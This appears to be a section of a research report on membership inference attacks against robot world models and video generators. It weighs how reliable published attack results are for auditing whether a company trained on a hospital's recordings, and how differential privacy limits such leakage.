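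The divergence test also separated members from non-members on Krull, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. Ng treats this as independent support for the reconstruction result. But a tiny p-value only means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 8,400 records in each group, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would produce the same p-value and give an attack an AUC of only 0.53.

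### Why the loss test failed

The loss test flagged no members at the 1% threshold on the IRIS model, even though the reconstruction attack had worked well on it. In five of the study's eight loss evaluations, the test scored below chance, meaning that members tended to have a higher loss than non-members.

Ng's explanation is that different policies collected the members and the non-members. A skilled player and a clumsy one reach different parts of a game, and some parts are harder to predict. Suppose training on a trip lowers its loss by 0.3, but Parcelwright's robots recorded the members in a crowded lobby, where loss is 1.0 higher than in the quiet corridors where they recorded the non-members. The members' loss then averages 0.7 higher, so a test that treats low loss as a sign of membership ranks the two groups backwards. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help the hospital, because the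 test would then pick out trips recorded in lobbies, whether or not they were used in training.

According to Ng, the mismatch overwhelms likelihood-based scores but leaves the pixel signal intact. However, the mismatch could also have inflated the pixel result. Ng concludes that memorisation in world models that generate pixels is concentrated in the decoder pathway. For language models, by contrast, loss is the standard tool for inferring membership.

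The disagreement between the tests doesn't establish that the memorisation is in the decoder, though it may well be. Reconstruction error depends on the encoder, the dynamics model and the decoder, so one can't tell from a low error which of them memorised the recording. A loss test that mostly measures difficulty can't rule out memorisation in the dynamics model either. A more direct check would encode a recorded frame, decode it without using the dynamics model, and test whether the error is lower for members. It would also repeat the loss test on members and non-members that the same policy collected.

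Research on image generators offers some support for the decoder's importance. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) reports that diffusion models memorise unevenly across their latent space, and that the unevenness closely tracks how much the decoder distorts distances there.

### Loss tests on generators that predict tokens

A loss test can work on a model that predicts tokens if the members and non-members are similar enough. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on image generators that predict tokens much as IRIS does. The members were 10,000 ImageNet training images, and the non-members were 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. On the largest model, VAR-d30, with 2.1 billion parameters, a test using loss alone had an AUC of 0.755. Members did have lower loss this time,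 but the test identified only 4.95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the attacks taken unchanged from work on language models, the best identified 16.68% at the same rate.

The team then exploited the fact that these generators train both with and without a label for the image. For each token $t_n$, with $c$ as the label and $\varnothing$ as an empty label, they took the difference

$$p(t_n \mid t_{<n}, c) - p(t_n \mid t_{<n}, \varnothing)$$

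and fed these differences to the language-model attacks. The share of members caught rose to 94.57%. The subtraction probably helps because a plain blue sky is easy to predict with or without the label, so its easiness cancels out.

In a world model, the recorded actions could take the place of the label. An attacker would measure how much more likely the recorded frames become when the model receives the right actions than when it receives none. But IRIS is always trained with actions, so the attacker would have to approximate the likelihood without them, perhaps by averaging over random actions.

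Leakage depended heavily on model size, and the same attack caught only 3.05% of members on a VAR model with 310 million parameters. Leakage also varied with design. Attacks caught at most 3.40% of members on MAR, which produces its tokens with a small diffusion module and so gives no token probabilities. On eight ordinary diffusion models, the strongest attack caught at most 6.38%, and an attack using only the model's loss did no better than guessing. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that token predictors leak more because they reveal probabilities and make many separate predictions about each image. They acknowledge that the models also differed in size and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design.

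Their extraction attack showed the same gap between tokens and pixels as Ng's tests. Given the opening tokens of selected training images, VAR-d30 completed 698 of the images almost exactly. The completed tokens didn't match the originals, so the copying was visible only after decoding. This fits Ng's idea about the decoder, but a more mundane explanation is that two different tokens can decode to nearly the same patch of image, which lets a model reproduce a picture without reproducing its tokens.

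Someone with many recordings doesn't need to identify each one. In dataset inference, an auditor scores a set of suspected members and a set of known non-members from the same population, then tests whether the suspects' average is higher. If the gap between the groups is $d$ standard deviations, the auditor has about an even chance of a positive result at the 1% significance level with

$$P \approx 2\left(\frac{2.33}{d}\right)^2$$

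records in each set. For VAR-d30, four suspected images were enough, while diffusion models needed at least 200. The gap of 0.67 implied by the DreamerV3 result on Krull would need about 24 trips in each set, which the hospital has. It would also need 24 comparable trips that Parcelwright certainly didn't use, and the trips would have to be reasonably independent of one another.

A recording can also score high without having been used in training. *MGI* (2026) found that membership tests on VAR are worse at telling training images from images the model generated than from unseen real ones. If a partner's archive mixes real corridor footage with clips from Parcelwright's simulator, the simulated clips could be mistaken for training data. To address this, *MGI* filters out likely generated images first and uses signals from both the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) and the part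 that generates latents.

### Sensor readings without pictures

Robots also record wheel speeds, distances and motor currents. The closest tests on such data involve electricity meters and brain recordings.

Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, attacked models that fill gaps in electricity readings. They hid one day out of a month, let the model fill it in, and measured the error. On its own, this error was nearly useless, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.55. They then divided it by the error of a reference model that hadn't trained on the record:

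$$R(x) = \frac{L_{\text{target}}(x)}{L_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If a day is hard for both models to reconstruct, both errors are large and $R$ stays near 1. If the target has an error of 2 where the reference has 4, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the day was in the target's training data. The AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.77 for targets trained from scratch, and to between 0.85 and 0.90 for targets fine-tuned from a public model. For the fine-tuned targets, the attack identified 56% to 75% of the training data, but at a false-positive rate of 10%.

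In the first set-up, Taleb and colleagues made the public and private sets by splitting one dataset at random. The experiment therefore doesn't test its intended claim, that the attacker's data needn't resemble the private data.

This matters for a company that builds on a public video generator, because an attacker can use the public version as a reference. But if that generator never trained on hospital corridors, Parcelwright's model would outperform it on every hospital trip, including trips that Parcelwright never used. A low ratio might then show only that Parcelwright had trained on some hospital recordings.

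The meter models also leaked events inside the hidden window. They revealed 87% to 92% of peaks in electricity use, compared with 48% to 57% for similar models trained on other households. A peak can show when someone is at home. These figures are somewhat high because the team tested the target models only on records where the membership attack had already succeeded.

Forecasting is closer to what a dynamics model does. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict the next 20 values of a recording from the previous 100. One model was trained on overlapping windows of brain recordings from 20 people. A likelihood-ratio attack on single windows identified 7.41% of the training windows at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Combining all of a person's windows identified every person in the training data with no false positives,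 but each run had only 20 non-members, so the true false-positive rate could still be several per cent. Attacks on single windows also worked better when the model forecast further ahead, which suggests that longer rollouts might help an attacker too.

The perfect score came from an attacker with 64 shadow models, each trained on data from half of the people being tested. With shadow models trained on other people's data, the same attack identified only 8% of the members, and the best alternative attack identified 42%. One version of the likelihood-ratio attack, based on squared error, fell to an AUC of 0.44. Johansson and colleagues think the gap probably arises because the people whose data trained those shadow models differed from the people being tested. A competitor whose shadow models were trained only on data from its own buildings would face the same difficulty.

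### Tests that need only generated video

A partner renting Parcelwright's simulator can't see losses or probabilities. *VidLeaks* provides the most detailed evidence on what an attacker can learn from generated video alone. It tested three text-to-video generators, AnimateDiff, Mira and InstructVideo. The attacker has another model caption a video, sends the caption to the generator several times and computes two scores.

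One score is meant to detect a few memorised moments. The attacker extracts key frames from the original video and uses CLIP to measure how similar each generated frame is to each key frame. For each generated frame, the attacker averages only the $K$ highest similarities. If a frame's similarities to five key frames are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.85 with $K = 3$, compared with 0.61 over all five. The attacker then averages this score over the generated frames. Averaging over all frames of the original worked less well, apparently because the many ordinary frames hid the few memorised ones.

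The other score measures how much the generated videos vary. With $f_i$ as the CLIP vector of frame $i$, each video gets a consistency value at every frame after the first:

$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(f_i, f_{i-1}) + \cos(f_i, f_0)\big)$$

The attacker computes the standard deviation of $C_i$ across the repeated generations and averages it over the frames. A low average suggests that the recording was in the training set, because a memorised scene should develop much the same way each time. When the attacker had labelled examples to learn from, this score's AUC on AnimateDiff rose from 0.663 with two generations to 0.768 with five.

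The attack needs no internal values at any of its three access levels. The levels differ in what other data the attacker has. The first attacker has about 500 labelled members and 500 labelled non-members, and uses most of them to train a classifier. The second has only known non-members, and the third has only the video in question. The last column of the table shows a control, a classifier trained on the original videos without querying the generator. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

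| Generator | Labelled examples | Known non-members | Only the video | Control without queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AnimateDiff | 0.935; 49.6% | 0.887; 27.7% | 0.829; 12.6% | 0.684; 3.4% |
| Mira | 0.875; 12.0% | 0.853; 9.0% | 0.777; 5.1% | 0.821; 7.0% |
| InstructVideo | 0.980; 45.0% | 0.982; 59.3% | 0.970; 62.3% | 0.753; 2.4% |

The control does better than chance because the members and non-members came from different video collections. On Mira, the control beats the attacker who has only the video, although the control was trained on labelled examples. The results for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo are more convincing because the attack beats the control by a wide margin, especially at a false-positive rate of 1%. *VidLeaks* treats the control's performance as an upper limit on what the difference between collections could explain, but a stronger classifier might separate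 the collections better.

That difference may also partly explain why these video generators appear to leak so much more than the image diffusion models Kowalczuk and colleagues tested, where both groups came from ImageNet. The generators, the data and the attacks differ too.

An attacker with access to Parcelwright's simulator could give it the recording's real opening frames and actions, which are much more specific than a caption. This should make the key-frame score more useful. The variation score could become less useful, because any competent model will predict nearly the same thing every time for a robot driving down an empty corridor. The attacker would do better to choose moments when several things could happen, such as a lift opening on an unknown number of people.

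### What each design would expose

The best signal for an attacker depends on how the world model makes its predictions.

| Design | Signal in the outputs | Signal in the internal values | Membership tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent model with a decoder, such as DreamerV3 | Error in predicted frames | Divergence between inferred and predicted states | Ng, with weak to moderate pixel results on Krull |
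| Token predictor, such as IRIS | Error in predicted frames | Probability of the recorded tokens | Ng, with a strong pixel result and a failed loss test on Ms. Pac-Man |
| Diffusion model, such as GAIA-2 | Similarity to key frames, variation between samples | Error in removing noise from a recording | Image and text-to-video generators only |
| Latent predictor, such as a JEPA | Distance between predicted and actual vectors, if the interface returns them | The same distance | None |

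Checking a diffusion model's output for copied frames isn't enough to rule out membership inference. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) tracked a membership score during training on photographs of faces. The score began to distinguish training images from other images well before the generated images showed signs of memorisation. A diffusion-based driving simulator could therefore reveal which drives it was trained on even if it produced no recognisable copies.

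Models that predict only latents are the largest gap. *LeMémoire* (2026), for example, describes a JEPA world model that learns by minimising the squared distance between its predicted latent state and the encoder's actual one:

$$\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

An attacker who can obtain both vectors could use this distance as a membership score. The score should reveal little if Ng is right that memorisation sits mainly in the decoder, since the model has no decoder. It might reveal a good deal if the loss test on IRIS failed only because of how Ng's two groups were collected. A public encoder that a company keeps frozen would be a poor target, because it never trains on the private recordings.

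*How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) gives evidence that latent predictors can memorise training data. It tests a world model that predicts the outputs of DINO, an existing image encoder, in a simulated task where each situation has four possible continuations. During training, the model proposes several candidates and learns from the one nearest to what happened. The paper measures how often the model's samples match the continuation that followed in the training data, where chance is 25%. With four candidates, the match rate was 66% after 12,000 training steps and 92% after 24,000. On new situations, it stayed at chance. With 16 candidates, a model trained 1.5 times longer than usual matched only 31% of the time.

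The experiment suggests a membership attack, although it did not test one. Suppose a recording contains five such moments and the attacker draws one sample at each. If the moments are independent and the match rate is 92% for members and 25% for non-members, all five samples would match for about 66% of members and 0.1% of non-members. However, the 92% figure comes from a single training run on a task designed to be unpredictable. Most of a robot's trip offers no comparable choice, because a good model can predict the next metre of an empty corridor whether or not the recording was in its training data.

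## How far do the measured success rates apply to real fleets?

Peng and colleagues identified almost every demonstration that OpenVLA had trained on, and Ng did nearly as well with recordings of Ms. Pac-Man. A test on Parcelwright's models would probably do worse. Success rates depend on which non-members the researchers chose, how rare members are among the records tested, and how often the model trained on each record. A fleet can differ from the published experiments in all three.

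### Non-members from another time or place

If the non-members come from a different time, place or driver than the members, a membership test can succeed by detecting that difference. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found this problem in eight datasets that researchers had used to test membership attacks on large text and image models. Its methods separated members from non-members without querying any model, and they beat the best published attack on each dataset.

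One of the datasets, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The best attack identified 43.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. A rule based only on dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words appeared identified 94.7%.

Choosing non-members from almost the same time as the members doesn't fully solve the problem. In another dataset, which compares research papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month. If the hospital used trips from after the June release as its non-members, a new sign or uniform could similarly set them apart from the members.

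Image benchmarks have this flaw too. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark for vision-language models on which an earlier attack had reached an AUC of 0.82. On one part of it, a simple classifier reached 0.949 using only image features, without using the target model. They then built a benchmark of 6,000 images with members and non-members from similar sources and periods. On the new benchmark, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.515 and 0.583, and the published attacks fell to about 0.5.

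*FiMMIA* (2025) similarly reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it tested. It found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, but Das and colleagues had earlier identified 8.9% of that dataset's members from their captions at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Two groups can be similar on average and still contain a few records that are easy to tell apart. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides both a matched benchmark and a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can measure the effect of the mismatch.

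*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids most of the difficulty by using a language model saved partway through training. The members are records the model had already processed, and the non-members are records from the same dataset that it had not yet processed. Existing attacks had limited success. On a model with 70 million parameters, one attack caught about 2.5 times as many members as guessing would, but its advantage shrank on larger models. Parcelwright could run this test internally if it shuffled its trips and saved a copy of the model during the first pass through them.

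### Separating membership from other differences

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in the training data. Let $Y(1)$ be a record's membership score if the model trains on it, and $Y(0)$ its score if the model doesn't. For members $M$ and non-members $N$, the measured gap then splits into two parts:

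$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid M] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid N] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid M]}_{\text{effect of training}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid M] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid N]}_{\text{difference between the groups}}$$

In the earlier example of lobbies and corridors, if the score is the negative loss, the effect of training is +0.3 and the difference between the groups is −1.0, so the measured gap is −0.7.

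A classifier without access to the model, like those built by Das and colleagues or the control in *VidLeaks*, can show that members and non-members differ, but not how much that difference affected the attack, because the classifier and the attack may rely on different features.

A control model measures the effect more directly. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and counts only the target's extra accuracy as evidence of leakage. In the lobby example, an ideal control model would show a gap of −1.0, and subtracting that from the target's gap would leave the true effect of +0.3.

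The control model has to resemble the target, except that it wasn't trained on the records in question. A control model trained only on apartment blocks would mislead the hospital in the same way as a public reference model that had never trained on hospital corridors. Subtracting AUCs also works badly near the top of the scale, because with a control AUC of 0.95 the difference can't exceed 0.05.

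If the available non-members don't match the members well, an auditor can try to correct for the mismatch. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses the way the score varies with content among the available non-members to estimate what better-matched ones would have scored. But if every member comes from a lobby and every non-member from a corridor, the auditor has no data on how a lobby trip left out of training would score.

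### Checking the robot studies

Ng's AUC of 0.999 on Ms. Pac-Man is a poor guide to fleets until someone runs a further check. The members and non-members came from different policies, and neither of the study's abstracts reports a control model or a classifier that works without the model. The most useful control would be an IRIS model trained on other recordings by the policy that produced the members. If it reconstructed the members as well as the target model did, the AUC would reflect how well the target model had learned one style of play, not whether it had memorized particular recordings.

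Gomrokchi and colleagues don't say whether the same policy collected their members and non-members, and they don't report testing whether the two groups could be told apart without the model. Their classifier could therefore have succeeded by recognising a shared style of movement, which would be consistent with its later failure on random halves of one dataset.

Peng and colleagues' study has the strongest design of these, because its members and non-members came from the same source and it used OpenVLA before fine-tuning as a control. The control's AUC of 0.505 shows that members and non-members were about equally hard for the model before fine-tuning.

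That control covers only single-step action error on the Spatial part of LIBERO. The check on smoothness is indirect. Smoothness separated the halves almost perfectly on OpenVLA but poorly on π0-fast, so if the halves were the same for both models, smoother demonstrations in one half can't explain much of the OpenVLA result.

### When members are rare

In the earlier example of the hospital's 10,000 archived trips, most flags were wrong because members were rare. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of tested records that the company really used,

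$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Ng's best result is a TPR of 98% at a 1% FPR. Peng and colleagues report a TPR of 45% at a 0.1% FPR for single steps on the Spatial part with π0-fast. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct for each result.

| Share of records used | TPR 98% at 1% FPR | TPR 45% at 0.1% FPR |
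| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 92% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 31% |

If Parcelwright used 100 of 10,000 candidate recordings for training, Ng's test, which has the higher TPR, would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 99. The other test would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about ten. It misses more than half the members, but its flags are more reliable because its TPR is 450 times its FPR, compared with 98 times for Ng's.

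If the false-positive rate were 0.3% instead of the measured 0.1%, the second test would wrongly flag about 30 recordings, and only 60% of its flags would be correct. Peng and colleagues measured the rate on 10,000 non-member steps, so 0.1% corresponds to ten false positives. Those steps came from at most a few hundred demonstrations, and one unusual demonstration could account for all ten.

The hospital's situation may be quite different, because Parcelwright probably either removed all of the hospital's trips or kept them all. If so, the hospital would do better to pool its trips and test them as a group. But pooling also makes a false positive more likely if the hospital's trips differ from the comparison trips for some other reason. New flooring, for example, might be enough to shift the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 independent trips in each group, that shift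 would give about an even chance of a positive result at the 1% level, even if the model trained on none of them.

### More data and fewer repeats

OpenVLA's full training on the Spatial part drew 3.2 million examples from 216 demonstrations, or about 14,800 per demonstration, spread over that demonstration's steps. The same number of draws from comma.ai's largest dataset, which has 400,000 one-minute segments, would average eight per segment. Training on a large fleet's data may use each clip only once or a few times.

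The best evidence on training with so few repeats comes from language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to run the likelihood-ratio attack at scale. After a single pass over an amount of data suited to each model's size, the attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend as models grew. More passes usually made the attack stronger.

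| Model and training | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| 44 million parameters, one pass over all the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters, after the first of ten passes | 0.573 |
| 140 million parameters, after the tenth pass | 0.797 |

Adding data doesn't always reduce the leak, though. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for one pass over datasets of different sizes. The attack's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. Larger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed, so a company that expands its model faster than its archive could increase the risk.

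Examples used late in training also tended to be easier to identify. If Parcelwright trains on trips in chronological order, the newest trips would probably be the most exposed.

The attack was often wrong even about the examples it scored highest. On one model, 713 of the top 1,000 were members, compared with half of all candidates in the test. A world model might leak more in a single pass because each recording has far more numbers to predict than a paragraph does, but nobody seems to have tested this at fleet scale.

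Standard attacks may also underestimate the leak. They usually average the loss over a whole sequence, which discards information about how errors at different positions are correlated. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, replaced the average with a vector of losses, one per token, and modelled the correlations between them. In one test this raised the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.01% by a factor of up to 87.5, though the absolute gain was less alarming because the standard attack had caught hardly any. Losses at neighbouring steps of a robot's trip are surely correlated too, so Parcelwright shouldn't be much reassured if an attack based on average loss performs poorly.

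Fleet size can also mislead if a company uses its private data only in the final stage of training. 1X adapted its video generator with just 70 hours of robot data. If a company trains on a small final dataset many times over, its model may be closer to the fine-tuned OpenVLA than to a language model trained in one pass, even if it was first trained on a large amount of public video.

### When the same corridor appears every day

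Near-duplicates in a fleet's recordings, such as repeated trips past the same nurses' station, also weaken the evidence that membership tests provide about any one recording. As Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, adding one more recording barely changes the model's predictions if similar recordings already determine them.

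They show this with Gaussian process regression, a method that gives a variance for each prediction as well as a mean. One part of the likelihood-ratio score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{non}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{mem}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{non}}$ is the predictive variance without the record and $\sigma^2_{\text{mem}}$ is the variance with it. Suppose the model's uncertainty about a corridor starts with a variance of 1, and each recording has noise with a variance of 0.1. After $n$ recordings of the same view, the predictive variance is $1/(1+10n) + 0.1$. The first recording cuts it from 1.1 to about 0.19 and contributes 0.88 to the score. The twenty-first cuts it from 0.10498 to 0.10474 and contributes 0.001.

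Near-duplicates also make membership harder to define. If Parcelwright trained on Monday's trip past the nurses' station but not Tuesday's, a test might still flag Tuesday's. That is a false positive by the usual definition, but the hospital would be right to suspect that Parcelwright had trained on recordings from that corridor. This is another reason to test whole buildings instead of single trips.

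Removing exact duplicates before training did not fully stop language models from memorising sensitive information, according to Imperial College London research that Ntumba reports in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. Two trips down a corridor almost never produce exact duplicates to remove, since the light and the people change.

### Using a positive result in an ownership dispute

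If the hospital took Parcelwright to court with a positive membership test, it would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a company that didn't use the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for ordinary records and a company's production model. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance of a positive result on the disputed recording if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that would require retraining the model many times, and an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the budget.

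Testing other unused trips doesn't measure the false-positive rate for the trip in dispute. Suppose that a model trained without the disputed trip has a loss of 0 or 1 on it with equal probability, depending on chance events in training, but always has a loss of 1 on other unused trips. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a measured false-positive rate of zero on the other trips. If Parcelwright hadn't trained on the disputed trip, the test would still flag it half the time.

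Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One uses a canary, a random marker that the owner puts in the data in advance. The owner picks the marker uniformly from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and later ranks every possible marker by the model's loss. If the model didn't train on the data and the choice of marker had no other influence on it, the chance that the real one ranks among the top $k$ is at most

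$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The hospital could have chosen one of 1,000 printed patterns at random and put it beside a lift before it ended the contract in March. Treating a top-ten rank for that pattern as a positive result would then give a false-positive rate of at most 1%, without shadow models. To rank the patterns fairly, the hospital would have to insert all 1,000, including the real one, into the same footage in the same way.

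A company that sells recordings could instead choose at random which half to deliver and keep the rest private. If the buyer's model had trained on neither half, any difference in score between the halves would be due to the random split, and the seller could calculate how likely a difference that large would be. This works only if the buyer can't get the withheld recordings, or anything derived from them, elsewhere.

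Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks in the training data and the extraction of a substantial piece of it. If Parcelwright's simulator drew a long, unpredictable notice from a ward wall without being given it as input, that would be much stronger evidence than a low loss, provided the notice did not appear in public photographs.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the dispute from the model owner's side. Parcelwright's best answer might be a reliable record of the data used in each training run. A court could order Parcelwright to disclose that record, which would be stronger evidence than any number of queries to a robot.

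### Whether the model itself is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous. According to Even and colleagues, recent guidance from data protection authorities emphasises using attacks to decide whether a model is personal data.

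Dodd and colleagues say that testing at low false-positive rates fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard for singling people out, citing the Board's opinion and 2025 guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

A membership test shows only whether the company used a recording, so it is incomplete evidence of what a model reveals about people. In the language models Hayes and colleagues tested, training examples that were easy to identify as members weren't easier to extract. Among the members they correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence.

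A failed membership inference attack is also weak evidence of anonymity. It may have failed only because the attacker used average loss, had too few shadow models or tested a corridor with hundreds of near-duplicate recordings. The patient most at risk may be the one who appeared in a single unusual trip, and a random sample of the fleet's recordings would probably leave that trip out.

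## What reduces the leakage, and what does it cost?

When one membership attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can work, but it requires noise that makes models worse, and its guarantees on robot tasks have so far been weak. Other defences against membership inference and extraction degrade the model less, but they only make known attacks less accurate and don't guarantee protection against new ones.

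### The limit that differential privacy sets

Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of differential privacy, which makes precise how much one record may change the outcome of training. Let $h$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

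$$\Pr[h(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[h(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose $D$ includes a certain hospital trip and $D'$ is the same data without it. Whatever the attacker does, some trained models will lead to the answer "member" and others won't. Let $S$ be the set of models that lead to "member". The true-positive rate is then the chance that $h(D)$ falls in $S$, and the false-positive rate is the chance that $h(D')$ does, so

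$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

This limit holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows every other record and can train any number of shadow models. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ and applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, $1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\epsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) + \delta$. The table shows the tighter of the two limits, assuming $\delta$ is negligible.

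| $\epsilon$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An $\epsilon$ of 1 is a real constraint. An $\epsilon$ of 8 permits an almost perfect attack, although it doesn't mean that one exists.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

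1. Draw a random batch, including each record with a small probability $q$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ for each record separately.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a chosen limit $C$.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and update the weights.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivORL*, write the third step as

$$\text{Clip}_C(g) = \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|_2}\Big)\,g$$

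If the clipping threshold $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 4 is scaled down to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. No record can then shift the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Each step still leaks a little, so an accounting method adds up the leakage over the whole run to give the final $\epsilon$.

Noise slows learning, and clipping reduces what the model learns from the most informative recordings. Clipping shrinks large gradients, which tend to come from recordings that the model predicts badly, such as a robot's only encounter with a flooded corridor.

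### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers whatever the company treats as one record. If Parcelwright treats each transition as one record, the guarantee hides whether a particular fifth of a second of sensor data was in the training set, but nobody is likely to need to know about an interval that short.

If a group of $k$ records is removed one at a time, each removal can change the probabilities by another factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, so the basic bound for the group is $k\epsilon$ (and $\delta$ grows as well). A strict-sounding $\epsilon = 0.1$ per transition therefore becomes $\epsilon = 50$ for a 500-step trajectory, which allows the probabilities to change by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. For one of Parcelwright's ten-minute trips, with 3,000 transitions, the bound is $\epsilon = 300$. A tighter analysis might give a smaller number, but the reduction would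 have to be enormous to make a practical difference.

Protecting each trajectory still leaves the building poorly protected. If a hospital supplied 1,000 trips, each protected at $\epsilon = 1$, the basic bound for all its trips together is $\epsilon = 1{,}000$, which is too weak to be useful. The hospital's floor plan also gets little protection, because all 1,000 trips reveal it and removing any one barely changes what the model learns about it.

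Parcelwright could treat each building as one record and clip its combined contribution, but it has only a few dozen buildings. Private training works best when each step averages over many records but rarely uses any particular one. A step that uses 30 records includes each one with a probability of 0.1% if the dataset has 30,000 trajectories, but 75% if it has 40 buildings.

### A private dynamics model

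The closest published work to a private world model is PriMORL, the system that Rio and colleagues built. It trains several dynamics models together to predict the next state and reward. The states are short lists of numbers, not camera images. To protect whole trajectories, PriMORL trains on each selected trajectory separately, clips the resulting change in the weights to length $C$, averages the changes and adds noise with standard deviation

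$$\frac{zC}{qK}$$

where $K$ is the number of trajectories and $z$ sets the strength of the noise.

The policy then trains entirely on the private models' predictions. Anything computed from a private model without going back to the data keeps that model's privacy guarantee, so training the policy uses no additional $\epsilon$. This benefit would be lost if the method mixed real recordings into this stage, or if it trained the policy as DreamerV3 does, because each DreamerV3 rollout starts from a stored observation.

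The table compares PriMORL with MOPO, a similar method without privacy. Scores run up to about 1,000, and each task had 30,000 recorded trajectories.

| Task | MOPO | PriMORL, less noise | PriMORL, more noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 796 | 817 ($\epsilon$ = 22.3) | 779 ($\epsilon$ = 5.1) |
| Cartpole, balancing | 976 | 816 ($\epsilon$ = 85.0) | 758 ($\epsilon$ = 8.2) |
| Cartpole, swinging up | 805 | 772 ($\epsilon$ = 94.2) | 698 ($\epsilon$ = 17.0) |

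Both the loss in performance and the protection are modest. Only the result at $\epsilon = 5.1$ meaningfully limits an attack, and only at very low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, an attack could identify at most about 16% of members. Rio and colleagues argue that $\epsilon$ values between 10 and 100 can still protect people in practice, because the definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model and only has to decide whether one known trajectory was included. They may be right, but they didn't run an attack to check.

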